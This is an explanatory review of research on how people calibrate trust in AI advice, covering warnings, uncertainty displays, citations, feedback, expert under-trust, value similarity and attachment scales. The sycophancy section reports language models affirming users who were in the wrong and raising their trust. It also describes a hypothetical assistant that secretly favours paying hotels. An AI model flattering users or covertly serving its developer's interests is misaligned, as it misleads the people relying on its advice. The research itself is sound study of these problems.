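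A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. People agreed with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with the human advisers in 65%. GPT-5 had a higher agreement rate even in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a track record, so people seem to begin with high trust in AI and lower it only if they see errors. The comparison favours GPT-5 in one respect, because many of the human advisers did not know the answers. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long.

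People can rate AI advice highly without acting on it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their donations did not differ between the three conditions. This result is another reason not to infer reliance from ratings, though it does not measure calibration because a donation has no correct answer.

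### Warnings and disclosed limitations

The simplest way to correct over-trust is to tell people that the system makes mistakes. Liao and Sundar gave participants one of four versions of the health assistant:

- no way to verify the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- an optional button for checking the evidence
- a button that participants had to click before continuing

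The warning icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button to check. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it. They may have been more sceptical from the start, which makes the result harder to interpret for the optional button but not for the required one. The experiment measured how credible people found false claims, so it cannot show whether checking would also have reduced their trust in true ones.

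*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke et al., 2026) studied a more detailed disclosure. In the study, 418 people in the UK saw 15 predictions by an AI system that classifies skin lesions. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the image regions that had influenced it. Beforehand, four groups saw either no examples, examples of confident predictions, examples of unconfident ones, or both kinds. A fifth group saw both kinds and also learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the prediction.

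Only this last disclosure had a fairly consistent effect, and only on ratings of individual predictions. Compared with the group that saw no examples, it changed how closely these ratings matched the system's performance, but the result depended on which of six performance measures the researchers used. Scores on a 30-item trust questionnaire did not differ significantly once the analysis accounted for participants' backgrounds, including their general tendency to trust AI.

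The set of 15 cases that a participant happened to see accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust in individual predictions and the system's performance, compared with about 3% for the disclosures. Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed how good the predictions were. However, they calculated most of the benchmarks from the cases themselves, so the gap would vary between sets even if every trust rating were the same. The set accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings alone.

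Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising, because they never learned which predictions were right.

### Showing uncertainty

Unlike a general warning, a confidence score might help people see which answers to doubt. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three ways of showing a model's uncertainty with showing none. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

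One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole response. Another saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and a third saw the response with uncertain words shaded red.

| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference (points) | Accuracy of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 | 65.7% |
| One score for the response | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 | 61.7% |
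| A score for each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 | 64.8% |

No display improved discrimination, which is the difference between how often people agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. Shading words made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The single score appears to have made discrimination worse, but the change was not statistically significant.

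The single score and the scores for reasoning steps also made people less confident in their own answers, but did not change their confidence in the AI's answers. People who saw scores for each step checked less, clicking links for 32% of questions instead of 56% and searching the web for 25% instead of 34%. They apparently relied on the diagram instead of outside evidence, which is risky when the scores come from the same model as the answer.

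Models often express high confidence in wrong answers, and the researchers chose not to select responses with accurate uncertainty scores. The experiment is therefore a fair test of what users would get from such a model, but not of what accurate scores could achieve.

### Explanations and citations

Explanations have had mixed results, perhaps partly because they take effort to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. If people would have to redo the task to check an explanation, they may accept it because it sounds reasonable.

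Citations should make an AI system's answers easier to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested citations with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 written questions, then saw an answer from CORA, an assistant that used Llama-4 Scout to answer from textbooks and guidelines. The physicians rated whether each passage CORA cited supported its answer, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

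Whether they followed the advice depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported it.

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | Gave up a right first answer when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| None supports the answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 8% (2 of 25) |

Citations that appeared to support CORA's advice made physicians rely on it more, whether the advice was right or wrong. Apparent support was still a useful sign of accuracy, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw a supporting citation and on 66% of the rest. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians had few other signs that it was wrong. A cited passage could be about the right disease or drug and still lack the evidence needed to answer the question.

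The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its citations more kindly. The figures for wrong advice are also based on only 48 decisions. Still, the pattern fits earlier experiments cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*. In those experiments, access to sources could help people identify wrong answers, but citations could also raise trust when they gave weak support.

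Showing people a model's reasoning may not protect them from its mistakes. In a study of rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, misleading answers from a model either failed to improve physicians' diagnoses or made them worse, and showing the model's reasoning did not prevent this. The physicians tended to rate the misleading answers less favourably, so they seem to have noticed a problem but been unable to correct for it. The study's estimates are very imprecise.

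### Making people answer first

Designers can make people think before they see the AI's answer, instead of adding information. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. According to *AI Watchdog*, such measures have reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations in tasks with a single decision. But in an experiment where 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, three such measures failed, particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

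Committing to an answer before seeing an AI's advice is not enough by itself to protect people from the AI's mistakes. The physicians who used CORA and the students who talked to AI assistants all answered first, and wrong advice still misled many of them.

An AI's agreement can also make people stick with a mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from 16 systems. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final choice. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were especially likely to make this error.

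Answering before seeing the AI's advice may therefore reduce over-reliance without helping people tell good advice from bad. The order may also matter less than designers expect. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which some doctors consulted an AI system before forming an opinion and others afterwards. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors who used conventional resources.

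### Letting users correct the system

Correcting an AI system's mistakes can distort people's view of it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had participants review a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. People who adjusted the boxes trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than people who only marked its output as right or wrong. Telling participants that the system was learning from their corrections made no significant difference.

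In two further experiments, the system identified the topic of a text, and participants adjusted the list of words most relevant to that topic. Which words are most relevant is partly a matter of opinion, and adjusting the list did not lower trust. The system's accuracy was constant in both tasks, but participants working with text came to believe it was improving, whereas those who worked with photographs believed it was getting worse.

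Correcting a misplaced box probably draws attention to an error, while choosing words may feel more like adjusting the system to one's taste. But the two tasks also differed in other ways, so subjectivity may not fully explain the results. In either case, users' trust changed when the system's accuracy did not, which makes calibration worse unless the change corrects trust that was initially too high or too low.

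### Telling people whether the advice was right

Telling people the correct answer after each decision produced the clearest improvement. Jones and colleagues randomly gave or withheld this feedback in their third experiment. The assistant argued for the right answer on either all or none of the first four questions, and then for a wrong answer on the last.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Persuaded on the last question, with feedback | Persuaded on the last question, without feedback |
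|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People relied much more on the assistant with the better record when they got feedback, but without feedback the record made no significant difference. The second experiment, which gave no feedback, had a similar result. An assistant that had been wrong four times persuaded 89% of participants and one that had been right four times persuaded 90%, even though participants rated the first assistant as wrong more often.

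There was a similar gap between reported trust and reliance in an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues. After the AI made errors, participants' trust ratings fell more than their reliance did. The experiment is one of six studies reviewed in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026).

Feedback helped people judge which adviser was more reliable, but it did not help them judge whether a particular piece of advice was right. The assistant with a perfect record was wrong on the last question, and it misled 67% of the people who knew its record, compared with 38% of those who did not. Following an adviser with a good record is reasonable, but it leaves people vulnerable when a usually reliable system makes a mistake. People also get no prompt feedback on many real decisions. It may take years to learn whether financial or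 career advice was right, and other factors that affect the outcome can make it hard to tell.

### Experts and under-trust

Researchers have studied over-trust more than under-trust, although *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that rejecting right advice can be as harmful as accepting wrong advice. Much of the evidence of under-trust comes from experts.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access to it. Physicians may have dismissed good answers, or they may have asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did.

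The experiment with CORA separates these possibilities better, because every physician saw the same answer to a given question. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so physicians who accepted every answer would have been right more often than the 82.6% they achieved. Despite the paper's title, physicians under-used the assistant on balance. They failed to correct 61 wrong first answers when CORA was right, and gave up 17 right ones when it was wrong.

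The quiz players made the same kinds of mistake. Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of opportunities to benefit from a right suggestion and that wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7% of cases. On other questions, the AI teammates could answer without approval unless the team had muted them. By muting unreliable teammates, teams gained 79% of the points that perfect muting would have gained. The players saw how often their AI teammates were right, which probably helped.

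Other studies found more harm from over-trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so the system became unreliable just after the radiologists had learned to trust it. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

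In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. They switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of these changes were from right to wrong. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it appeared to make them larger.

The mistakes experts make in trusting AI therefore depend on how accurate the AI is compared with them, and on whether they have evidence of its accuracy. Telling experts to trust AI more, or less, would help in some of these settings and do harm in others.

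There is much less evidence from real workplaces. None of the 96 papers that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed in 2023 reported a field study. The quiz tournaments had motivated players and real competition, but the researchers organised them and designed the questions to be hard for both people and AI. In most of the medical studies, doctors judged written cases or stored images and could not harm a patient. Nobody yet has a good estimate of how often people over-trust or under-trust AI in everyday use.

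### More accurate systems

Most of these experiments used models that are now well behind the best. The quiz teams used GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 in their first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The results are therefore better evidence of how people respond to right and wrong advice than of whether they now trust AI too much.

Confidence of 76% was far too high for the film advice, but it would be 19 points too low for an AI system that was right 95% of the time.

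Reliance can shift in the same way. The counts from the experiment with CORA imply that physicians' final answers were right in about 90% of cases when CORA was right and 34% when it was wrong. Suppose they responded in the same way to an assistant that was right 98% of the time:

0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 34% ≈ 89%

The physicians would be more accurate than before, but 9 points below the assistant alone, compared with 5 points below CORA. They would probably learn to rely more on such an assistant if they received feedback, but might not notice the improvement without it.

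As AI systems become more accurate, people also get fewer chances to learn what their errors look like. This may do little harm when experts can check the evidence themselves. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model's output was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong output. The pathologists could examine the tissue themselves, but someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often has no comparable evidence to check.

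## Shared values as a source of trust

People who cannot check a system's answers may judge it by whether it seems to share their values. This can be reasonable, because a system that acts for someone has to make choices that accuracy alone cannot settle. It can also mislead them, because a system can seem to share a person's values without doing so.

### Trusting those who want the same things

The idea comes from research on how people respond to technological risks. Few people can check a regulator's calculations about a nuclear plant or a pesticide. The psychologists Michael Siegrist, Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich argued that people instead trust those who seem to share their values. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth wrote in 2000 that trust depends on whether people feel an agency "shares similar goals, thoughts, values, and opinions" (quoted in Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, *More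 Similar Values, More Trust?*, 2021).

Risk researchers use the term "salient value similarity" for sharing the values that matter to the decision at hand. Two people who live near a forest may disagree about religion and still both trust an agency that puts protecting homes first. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a 2007 study of wildfire management by Vaske, Absher and Bright, which found that Colorado residents who thought the US Department of Agriculture shared their values also trusted it more.

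This research describes how people decide whom to trust. Whether they should decide this way depends on what they are trusting the other party to do.

### Why competence is not enough

Suppose two diagnostic programs each read the same 100 scans, 20 of which show a tumour, and each program is right on 80.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours missed | 1 | 12 |
| Healthy scans flagged | 19 | 8 |
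| Total errors | 20 | 20 |
| Cost if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm | 29 | 128 |
| Cost if a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss | 191 | 92 |

Most patients would want Program A. A very frail patient, for whom a biopsy is more dangerous than a slow-growing tumour, might want Program B. Both programs have the same reliability score because it counts every error equally, so patients cannot use it to decide which program to trust.

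Values matter even more when a system acts for someone, because it then meets situations nobody has tested it in. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* that past behaviour is little help in predicting what someone will do in unfamiliar circumstances, but knowing their values can help. In their example, a client who values beauty can trust an architect who shares that value to deliver a beautiful design.

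Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) develop this into an account of justified trust in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* They argue that trust in an assistant requires competence and alignment from both the assistant and the company that develops it.

| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It can do what it is supposed to do | It fits the user's values and interests |
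| Developer | It is able to build a capable assistant | It has the skill, motives and commitments to build an aligned one |

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls the corresponding attitudes competence trust and alignment trust.

Manzini and colleagues give the example of a user who thinks an assistant books holidays according to the user's preferences, when its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. Every booking might succeed, so the assistant's track record would not reveal the problem. Alignment can also fail when the developer means well. A medical assistant trained on a forum where laypeople discuss their illnesses may give advice that sounds convincing but is unsafe.

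Some philosophers object that it is a category error to speak of trusting a machine, because people can only rely on one. Manzini and colleagues reply, much as Lee and See did, that people can trust a system by trusting those who built it. This reply works well for the holiday assistant, where the company's motive is suspect, but less well for the medical assistant, where nobody involved had bad motives. In that case it is enough to ask what the system's behaviour prioritises, which doesn't require assuming that it has feelings or intentions.

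Users can rarely find out for themselves whether an assistant shares their values, because developers know far more than they do about what it optimises for. Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence from the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside regulators. Their argument is philosophical and was made before assistants could do most of what it describes, so it does not establish whether users would take notice of such evidence.

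### Three ways to measure value similarity

Researchers can compare a person's value profile with the system's, ask the person how similar the system seems, or infer the person's priorities from their choices.

Value profiles usually come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which lists ten, including security, benevolence, achievement and stimulation. In this theory, concern for others conflicts with the pursuit of personal success, and openness to change conflicts with conformity and security. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, people read short descriptions of someone with particular values and rate on a six-point scale how much that person resembles them.

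Chhogyal and colleagues propose a simple way to compare two profiles for a given task:

value-based trust = number of shared values − number of the person's values that conflict with the other's

If a client and an architect share two values and another of the client's values conflicts with one of the architect's, the score is 2 − 1 = 1. The formula gives every value the same weight, so two people who both care about cost and beauty would score as similar even if one always put cost first and the other always put beauty first.

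An AI system's values are harder to establish than a person's. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) put 15 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-4o at least ten times each and used the average or most common answer. When they compared these answers with the suggestions participants received while writing with the AI, most of the suggestions were neutral towards the stated values. A model's questionnaire answers may therefore reveal little about how it behaves in a particular task.

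Asking people how similar a system seems avoids this difficulty and lets them decide which values are relevant. However, perceived similarity may be a result of trust rather than its cause. Someone who likes a piece of advice may conclude that the adviser thinks as they do.

Inferring priorities from choices avoids questionnaires altogether. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, used this method in a simulated military search. At each site, an AI agent advises the person whether to send in an armoured robot first. The robot protects a soldier from any threat but takes time to deploy. The method assumes that the person weighs the two losses:

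cost = *w* × health lost + (1 − *w*) × time lost

Here *w* is the weight the person gives to health, from 0 to 1. In the simulation, deploying the robot takes 10 units of time, and meeting a threat without it reduces health by 10 units. Suppose a scan indicates a 90% chance of a threat. For a person with *w* = 0.6, deploying the robot gives a weighted loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4, and going in without it gives an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4. For a person with *w* = 0.4, the losses are 6 and 3.6, so only the first, more cautious person should deploy the robot.

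People do not always choose the option their weighting favors, so the method treats each choice as evidence of that weighting. Under the simulation's settings, the first person would deploy the robot about 80% of the time when deciding alone, and the second about 8%. If an agent initially considered both weights equally likely, advised against deploying, and then saw the person deploy anyway, it would become 91% confident that *w* was 0.6.

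The agent learns much less when the person follows its advice, because they may have done so out of trust. Suppose the person's trust is 0.6, which in this model means they simply accept the advice 60% of the time and otherwise decide for themselves. If the agent recommended deploying and the person complied, the agent's confidence that *w* was 0.6 would rise from 50% to only 59%. Trusting users therefore reveal less about their priorities, and an agent that has misjudged those priorities will be slower to find out.

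### Perceived similarity in a hostage rescue

Mehrotra and colleagues tested the link between values and trust with 89 people recruited through university mailing lists. Participants completed Schwartz's questionnaire and then imagined rescuing a hostage from a building with the help of an AI agent. Each participant met five agents built from their own answers. One promoted the participant's two most important values, another the next two, and so on down to the two least important.

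All five agents reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, so they appeared equally well informed. Their values showed only in the rest of their advice. For example, an agent built on the values of security and self-direction told the participant to hand the kidnapper over to the police, but let the participant choose the equipment. After each agent's advice, participants rated how similar its values were to their own and how much they trusted it.

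Participants gave higher trust ratings to agents whose values seemed more similar to their own (Kendall's tau = 0.46). If there were no ties, the more similar agent was also the more trusted in 73% of pairs of ratings. When participants had to choose one agent to take into the building, more than 72% took the one they had ranked highest on value similarity and trust.

The experiment was also meant to test the effect of actual similarity, but that part failed because participants, on average, thought the agent built on their third and fourth values was more like them than the one built on their top two. The researchers then dropped the intended ordering from the analysis, leaving only the correlation between two sets of ratings.

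That correlation has several possible explanations. People may trust an agent more because it seems similar to them, they may see it as more similar because they trust it, or sensible advice may increase both trust and perceived similarity. The analysis also pooled about five ratings from each person, so a participant who gave every agent high marks for everything would strengthen the correlation without having distinguished between the agents.

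The failure may still support the idea that only salient values count. When the agent built on lower-ranked values seemed more similar, it most often promoted stimulation, benevolence and security. The agent built on the top values most often promoted self-direction, universalism and achievement, which have less to do with saving a hostage. Mehrotra and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results. They also suspect that some participants saw different values in the advice than its writers intended.

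### An agent that adopts its user's priorities

Bhat and colleagues changed an agent's priorities instead of its wording. In their experiment, 24 students each completed three missions with 40 sites to search, 23 of which contained a threat. They worked with a different agent on each mission. One had fixed priorities and assumed the student shared them. Another learned the student's priorities and used them to predict the student's behaviour, but still gave advice based on its own priorities. A third learned the student's priorities and adopted them. The order of the agents varied between students.

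| Average result | Did not learn | Learned but did not adopt | Learned and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust at the end (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Choices that matched the advice, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload rating | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Performance score | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The agent's learning the students' priorities made almost no difference to their trust until it acted on them. Because the researchers assigned each student an agent, this experiment is much better evidence of cause and effect than the hostage study.

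The differences in performance were not statistically significant, even though the score weighted health and time by each student's stated priorities. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the students usually had enough information to decide well without the agent. They also report that students acted similarly with every agent, so the extra agreement came mainly from advice that was closer to what the students chose. With 24 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain in performance.

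Some of the extra trust was probably appropriate. An agent that weighs health against time the way a student does gives advice that suits that student better, and this agent also lowered students' workload. However, students also felt they performed better with it, and their scores did not clearly show this.

Bhat and colleagues also simulated missions in which 30% or 70% of sites contained a threat. A mismatch in priorities had little effect on trust when threats were rare but reduced it sharply when they were common. This is because, under the simulation's assumptions, people with different priorities judge the advice differently only at sites with a threat. At those sites, someone who cares more about health wishes they had deployed the robot, and someone who cares more about time does not. At a site without a threat, deploying the robot only wastes time, so everyone judges the advice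 in the same way afterwards.

"High risk" here means more frequent threats, not more serious ones. More generally, values may matter when a task often forces a choice between things that people rank differently. But the simulated people changed their trust by a rule the researchers wrote, and the students all faced the same share of threats, 57.5%. Nobody has yet shown in this task that real people's trust depends on risk in the same way.

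Shared priorities did not guarantee trust, even in the simulation. Trust was generally low when both the person and the agent were extremely cautious. The agent recommended protection that made sense in advance, but the simulated person judged the advice by its outcome, and the protection often turned out to be unnecessary. Trust was then lower than it should have been, given that the agent's advice matched the person's priorities.

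### Sharing reasons and sharing decisions

The agent that adopted students' priorities also agreed with them more often, so the experiment cannot separate shared values from simple agreement. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). They gave 121 people in the US and UK eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. They used Schwartz's questionnaire to determine which value each person ranked higher, and so which option fit that person's values.

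Participants then read advice from three chatbots. For someone who ranked caring for others above achievement, the advice about the party would be:

| Chatbot | Advice | Chosen as the one to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Shares only the reasons | Stay home, because overstretching yourself would harm the friendship | 40% |
| Shares both | Go, because being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Shares only the decision | Go, because it will strengthen your reputation | 29% |

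In a study by Park and colleagues, two chatbots recommended the favoured decision and differed only in their reasons. Participants chose them about equally often, which does not support the paper's conclusion that people seeking advice favour a chatbot that reasons from their values. The difference in participants' choices came from a chatbot recommending the other option for reasons they accepted.

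The paper suggests that people may value hearing the case for the other side in terms they find persuasive. Or the questionnaire may have predicted their decisions badly, as general values seem to have done in the hostage study. The researchers inferred the favoured option from general values, so some participants who cared most about others may have wanted to stay home anyway, in which case the chatbot meant to disagree with them actually agreed.

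The preference disappeared when participants considered six new situations, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job applicants. No chatbot was significantly more popular than the others, and 12% of participants declined to consult any chatbot, while 38% declined to let one act for them. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that many people want more than shared values before they let a chatbot decide for them.

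### Agreement that carries no information

Agreement is evidence of shared values only if a system with different values would have been less likely to agree. Suppose an adviser who shares a person's values would approve of their plan 80% of the time, and an adviser who does not would approve 40% of the time. Approval then doubles the odds that the adviser shares the person's values. If a chatbot approves of almost any plan, its approval barely changes the odds.

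Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery by an AI system. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 11 language models, using 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average. The models included GPT-4o and others now well behind the best, so current rates may differ.

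The same paper's three experiments, with 2,405 people, are better evidence of how people respond to such agreement. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

People whose behaviour the AI had affirmed felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. In the conversations about real conflicts, they rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In the study of real conflicts and one of the studies of imagined conflicts, affirmation raised performance trust by 6 to 8% and moral trust by 6 to 9% on the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. It also made people 13% more likely to say they would return with similar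 questions.

The imagined conflicts are the clearest case of inflated trust. The affirming replies were bad advice by the readers' standard, but participants trusted the affirming chatbot more. They also thought it was more capable, although it had done nothing to demonstrate skill. Some described it as "objective" or "fair", so they seem to have taken its agreement as an independent judgement.

The comparison lacks a neutral baseline, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people losing trust in a chatbot that disapproved, rather than gaining trust in one that approved. Either way, their trust depended on whether they liked the verdict.

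The content of an AI's responses appears to matter more than their style. A warmer, more human style did not change how right participants thought they were. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) similarly found that matching users' opinions had much stronger effects than matching their personalities.

When people were told that the advice came from an AI, they trusted it less than identical advice attributed to a person, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

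Cheng and colleagues warn that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because users like it and come back. Manzini and colleagues were concerned about this same conflict of interest. A chatbot that always takes the user's side may look aligned with the user while mainly serving the company's interest in retaining them.

### Language models rating one another

In *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025) studied the effect of shared values on trust using language-model agents instead of human participants. They instructed pairs of agents to hold particular values from Schwartz's list, had them talk, and asked each to rate the other. After English conversations about choosing housing, average trust was 4.5 for pairs with identical values and 2.1 for pairs with opposed values. The gap was smaller in Japanese,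 with averages of 4.2 and 3.4.

These results are evidence about models, not people. The models' training data probably included many statements that similar people get on well, and perhaps descriptions of Schwartz's theory. The researchers also chose the model that followed instructions about values most closely, and gave each agent a single value, whereas people have to balance many.

Such ratings could still matter if AI agents start choosing which other agents to work with. Chhogyal and colleagues consider a client who hires a carpenter, who in turn needs a painter. In their example, the painter scores 1 by the carpenter's own values. The score falls to −1 if the carpenter counts only the values all three share and subtracts any conflict between the painter's values and those of the client or the carpenter. A user with good reason to trust one agent may therefore have much less reason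 to trust the agents it delegates to.

### When similarity improves calibration

Knowing a system's values should improve trust calibration when it helps people predict what the system will do for them. For example, two programs that detect tumours may both be right 80% of the time, but Program A treats missed tumours as the worst error and Program B treats false alarms as the worst. A frail patient who knows this can better judge which one to trust than a patient who knows only their accuracy. But shared values are not evidence that either program can recognise a tumour, so a patient who thinks a program is more accurate because it shares their values trusts it too much.

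The values must also be the ones that guide the system's behaviour. Gao and colleagues gave 149 people in India and the US two writing tasks with an AI assistant. Those who first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values relied on the AI 20% less on average, measured by how much of the final essay the AI had written. Most of its suggestions were neutral towards those values, so participants seem to have reacted more to the chart than to the suggestions.

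That reaction may still have been useful, because people often accept AI suggestions that make their writing more generic. Participants who saw the chart without a comparison to their own values also wrote more distinctive essays. But the experiment measured how much people relied on the AI, not whether they became better at choosing which suggestions to accept, so it cannot show whether their trust was better calibrated.

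Even real similarity between a person's values and an AI system's can be the wrong goal. Bhat and colleagues note that a person's priorities may not be the best ones for the task, so an agent that adopts them completely could win trust and still harm the result. For example, someone in a quarrel may want approval above all, and a chatbot that adopts that priority will give it to them. Manzini and colleagues require alignment with a user's interests as well as their values, which rules out this kind of match, but researchers then need a way to judge a person's interests other than asking what they prefer.

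A stricter experiment would vary a system's priorities and its claims about them separately. For example, some users could have a holiday assistant that served their preferences, while others had one that favoured hotels that paid for access. Half of each group would also receive warm assurances that the assistant shared their values. Well-calibrated users would trust the biased assistant less after a few bookings, and the assurances would not affect their trust. If the assurances raised trust and the bias did not lower it, users would need outside evidence about whose interests the assistant served.

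## Scales for closeness and attachment to AI

People may also trust a system because they feel close to it. Psychologists have mostly measured this closeness by adapting questionnaires about friends, lovers, parents and therapists. The original questions were often written about a partner who has feelings and can leave, so researchers have to decide what the answers mean when the partner is software.

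### Emotional trust

Cognitive trust is based on evidence, while affective (emotional) trust is based on feelings such as warmth and security. Someone might let a chatbot check their tax return because it has been right before, and tell it about their divorce because it seems kind.

Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies that measured trust in AI with questionnaires in *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They note that emotional trust between people often goes beyond what they know about each other justifies, which makes it a risk to calibration. They expect emotional trust to matter most for systems that seem human and that people use regularly, and cognitive trust to matter most where errors are dangerous, as with self-driving cars. Both kinds of trust would therefore matter when someone asks a companion chatbot about chest pain.

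*Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024) presents a scale for both kinds of trust. In the study, 151 people in the United States read short stories about an AI or human agent, such as a tutor or a diagnostic service, and rated the agent on scales between opposite adjectives. The final version has 18 adjective pairs for cognitive trust and nine for emotional trust.

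The scores for emotional and cognitive trust correlated at 0.78. This is probably partly because the stories were meant to inspire either high or low trust, but the two kinds of trust are also hard to separate. The researchers dropped six word pairs that did not belong clearly enough to one factor, including "insincere–sincere" and "malicious–benevolent". Shang and colleagues cite one team that used benevolence and integrity to measure emotional trust in AI and another that counted them as cognitive. Both choices make sense, because a person can have reasons to believe that someone means well, and that belief tends to produce warmth.

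### Overlapping circles

The simplest measure of closeness is the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, which Aron and colleagues published in 1992. People pick the picture that fits the relationship from a set of seven. Each picture shows two circles, one for themselves and one for the other party, and the circles range from separate to almost completely overlapping. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, asked participants "Which image best describes your relationship with the AI chatbot".

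*Immersive Video Effects Persist Beyond Exposure* (2026) notes that scores for human relationships agree well with those from other measures of closeness. The pictures also suit AI because they do not imply that the other party has feelings. But people can interpret the overlap in different ways. A programmer who works with an assistant all day might choose heavily overlapping circles because their work has merged, without feeling any affection.

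In *Measuring Machine Companionship*, Banks (2025) used the overlapping circles to measure closeness among 467 people in the US and UK who used text-based AI socially. Three quarters of them used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Banks also used their answers to develop a 12-item scale of companionship with AI. Seven items concern an enriching exchange ("My connection with [name] makes me better") and five concern togetherness ("involves mutual care"). People who scored higher on either part, especially togetherness, chose circles that overlapped more.

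Enriching exchange was strongly associated with practical motives (standardised coefficient 0.78), although Banks had expected people who valued the relationship for its own sake to care less about the AI's usefulness. In a second sample of 249 people, a two-factor model again fitted better than a one-factor model, but its RMSEA of 0.098 was well above the usual limit.

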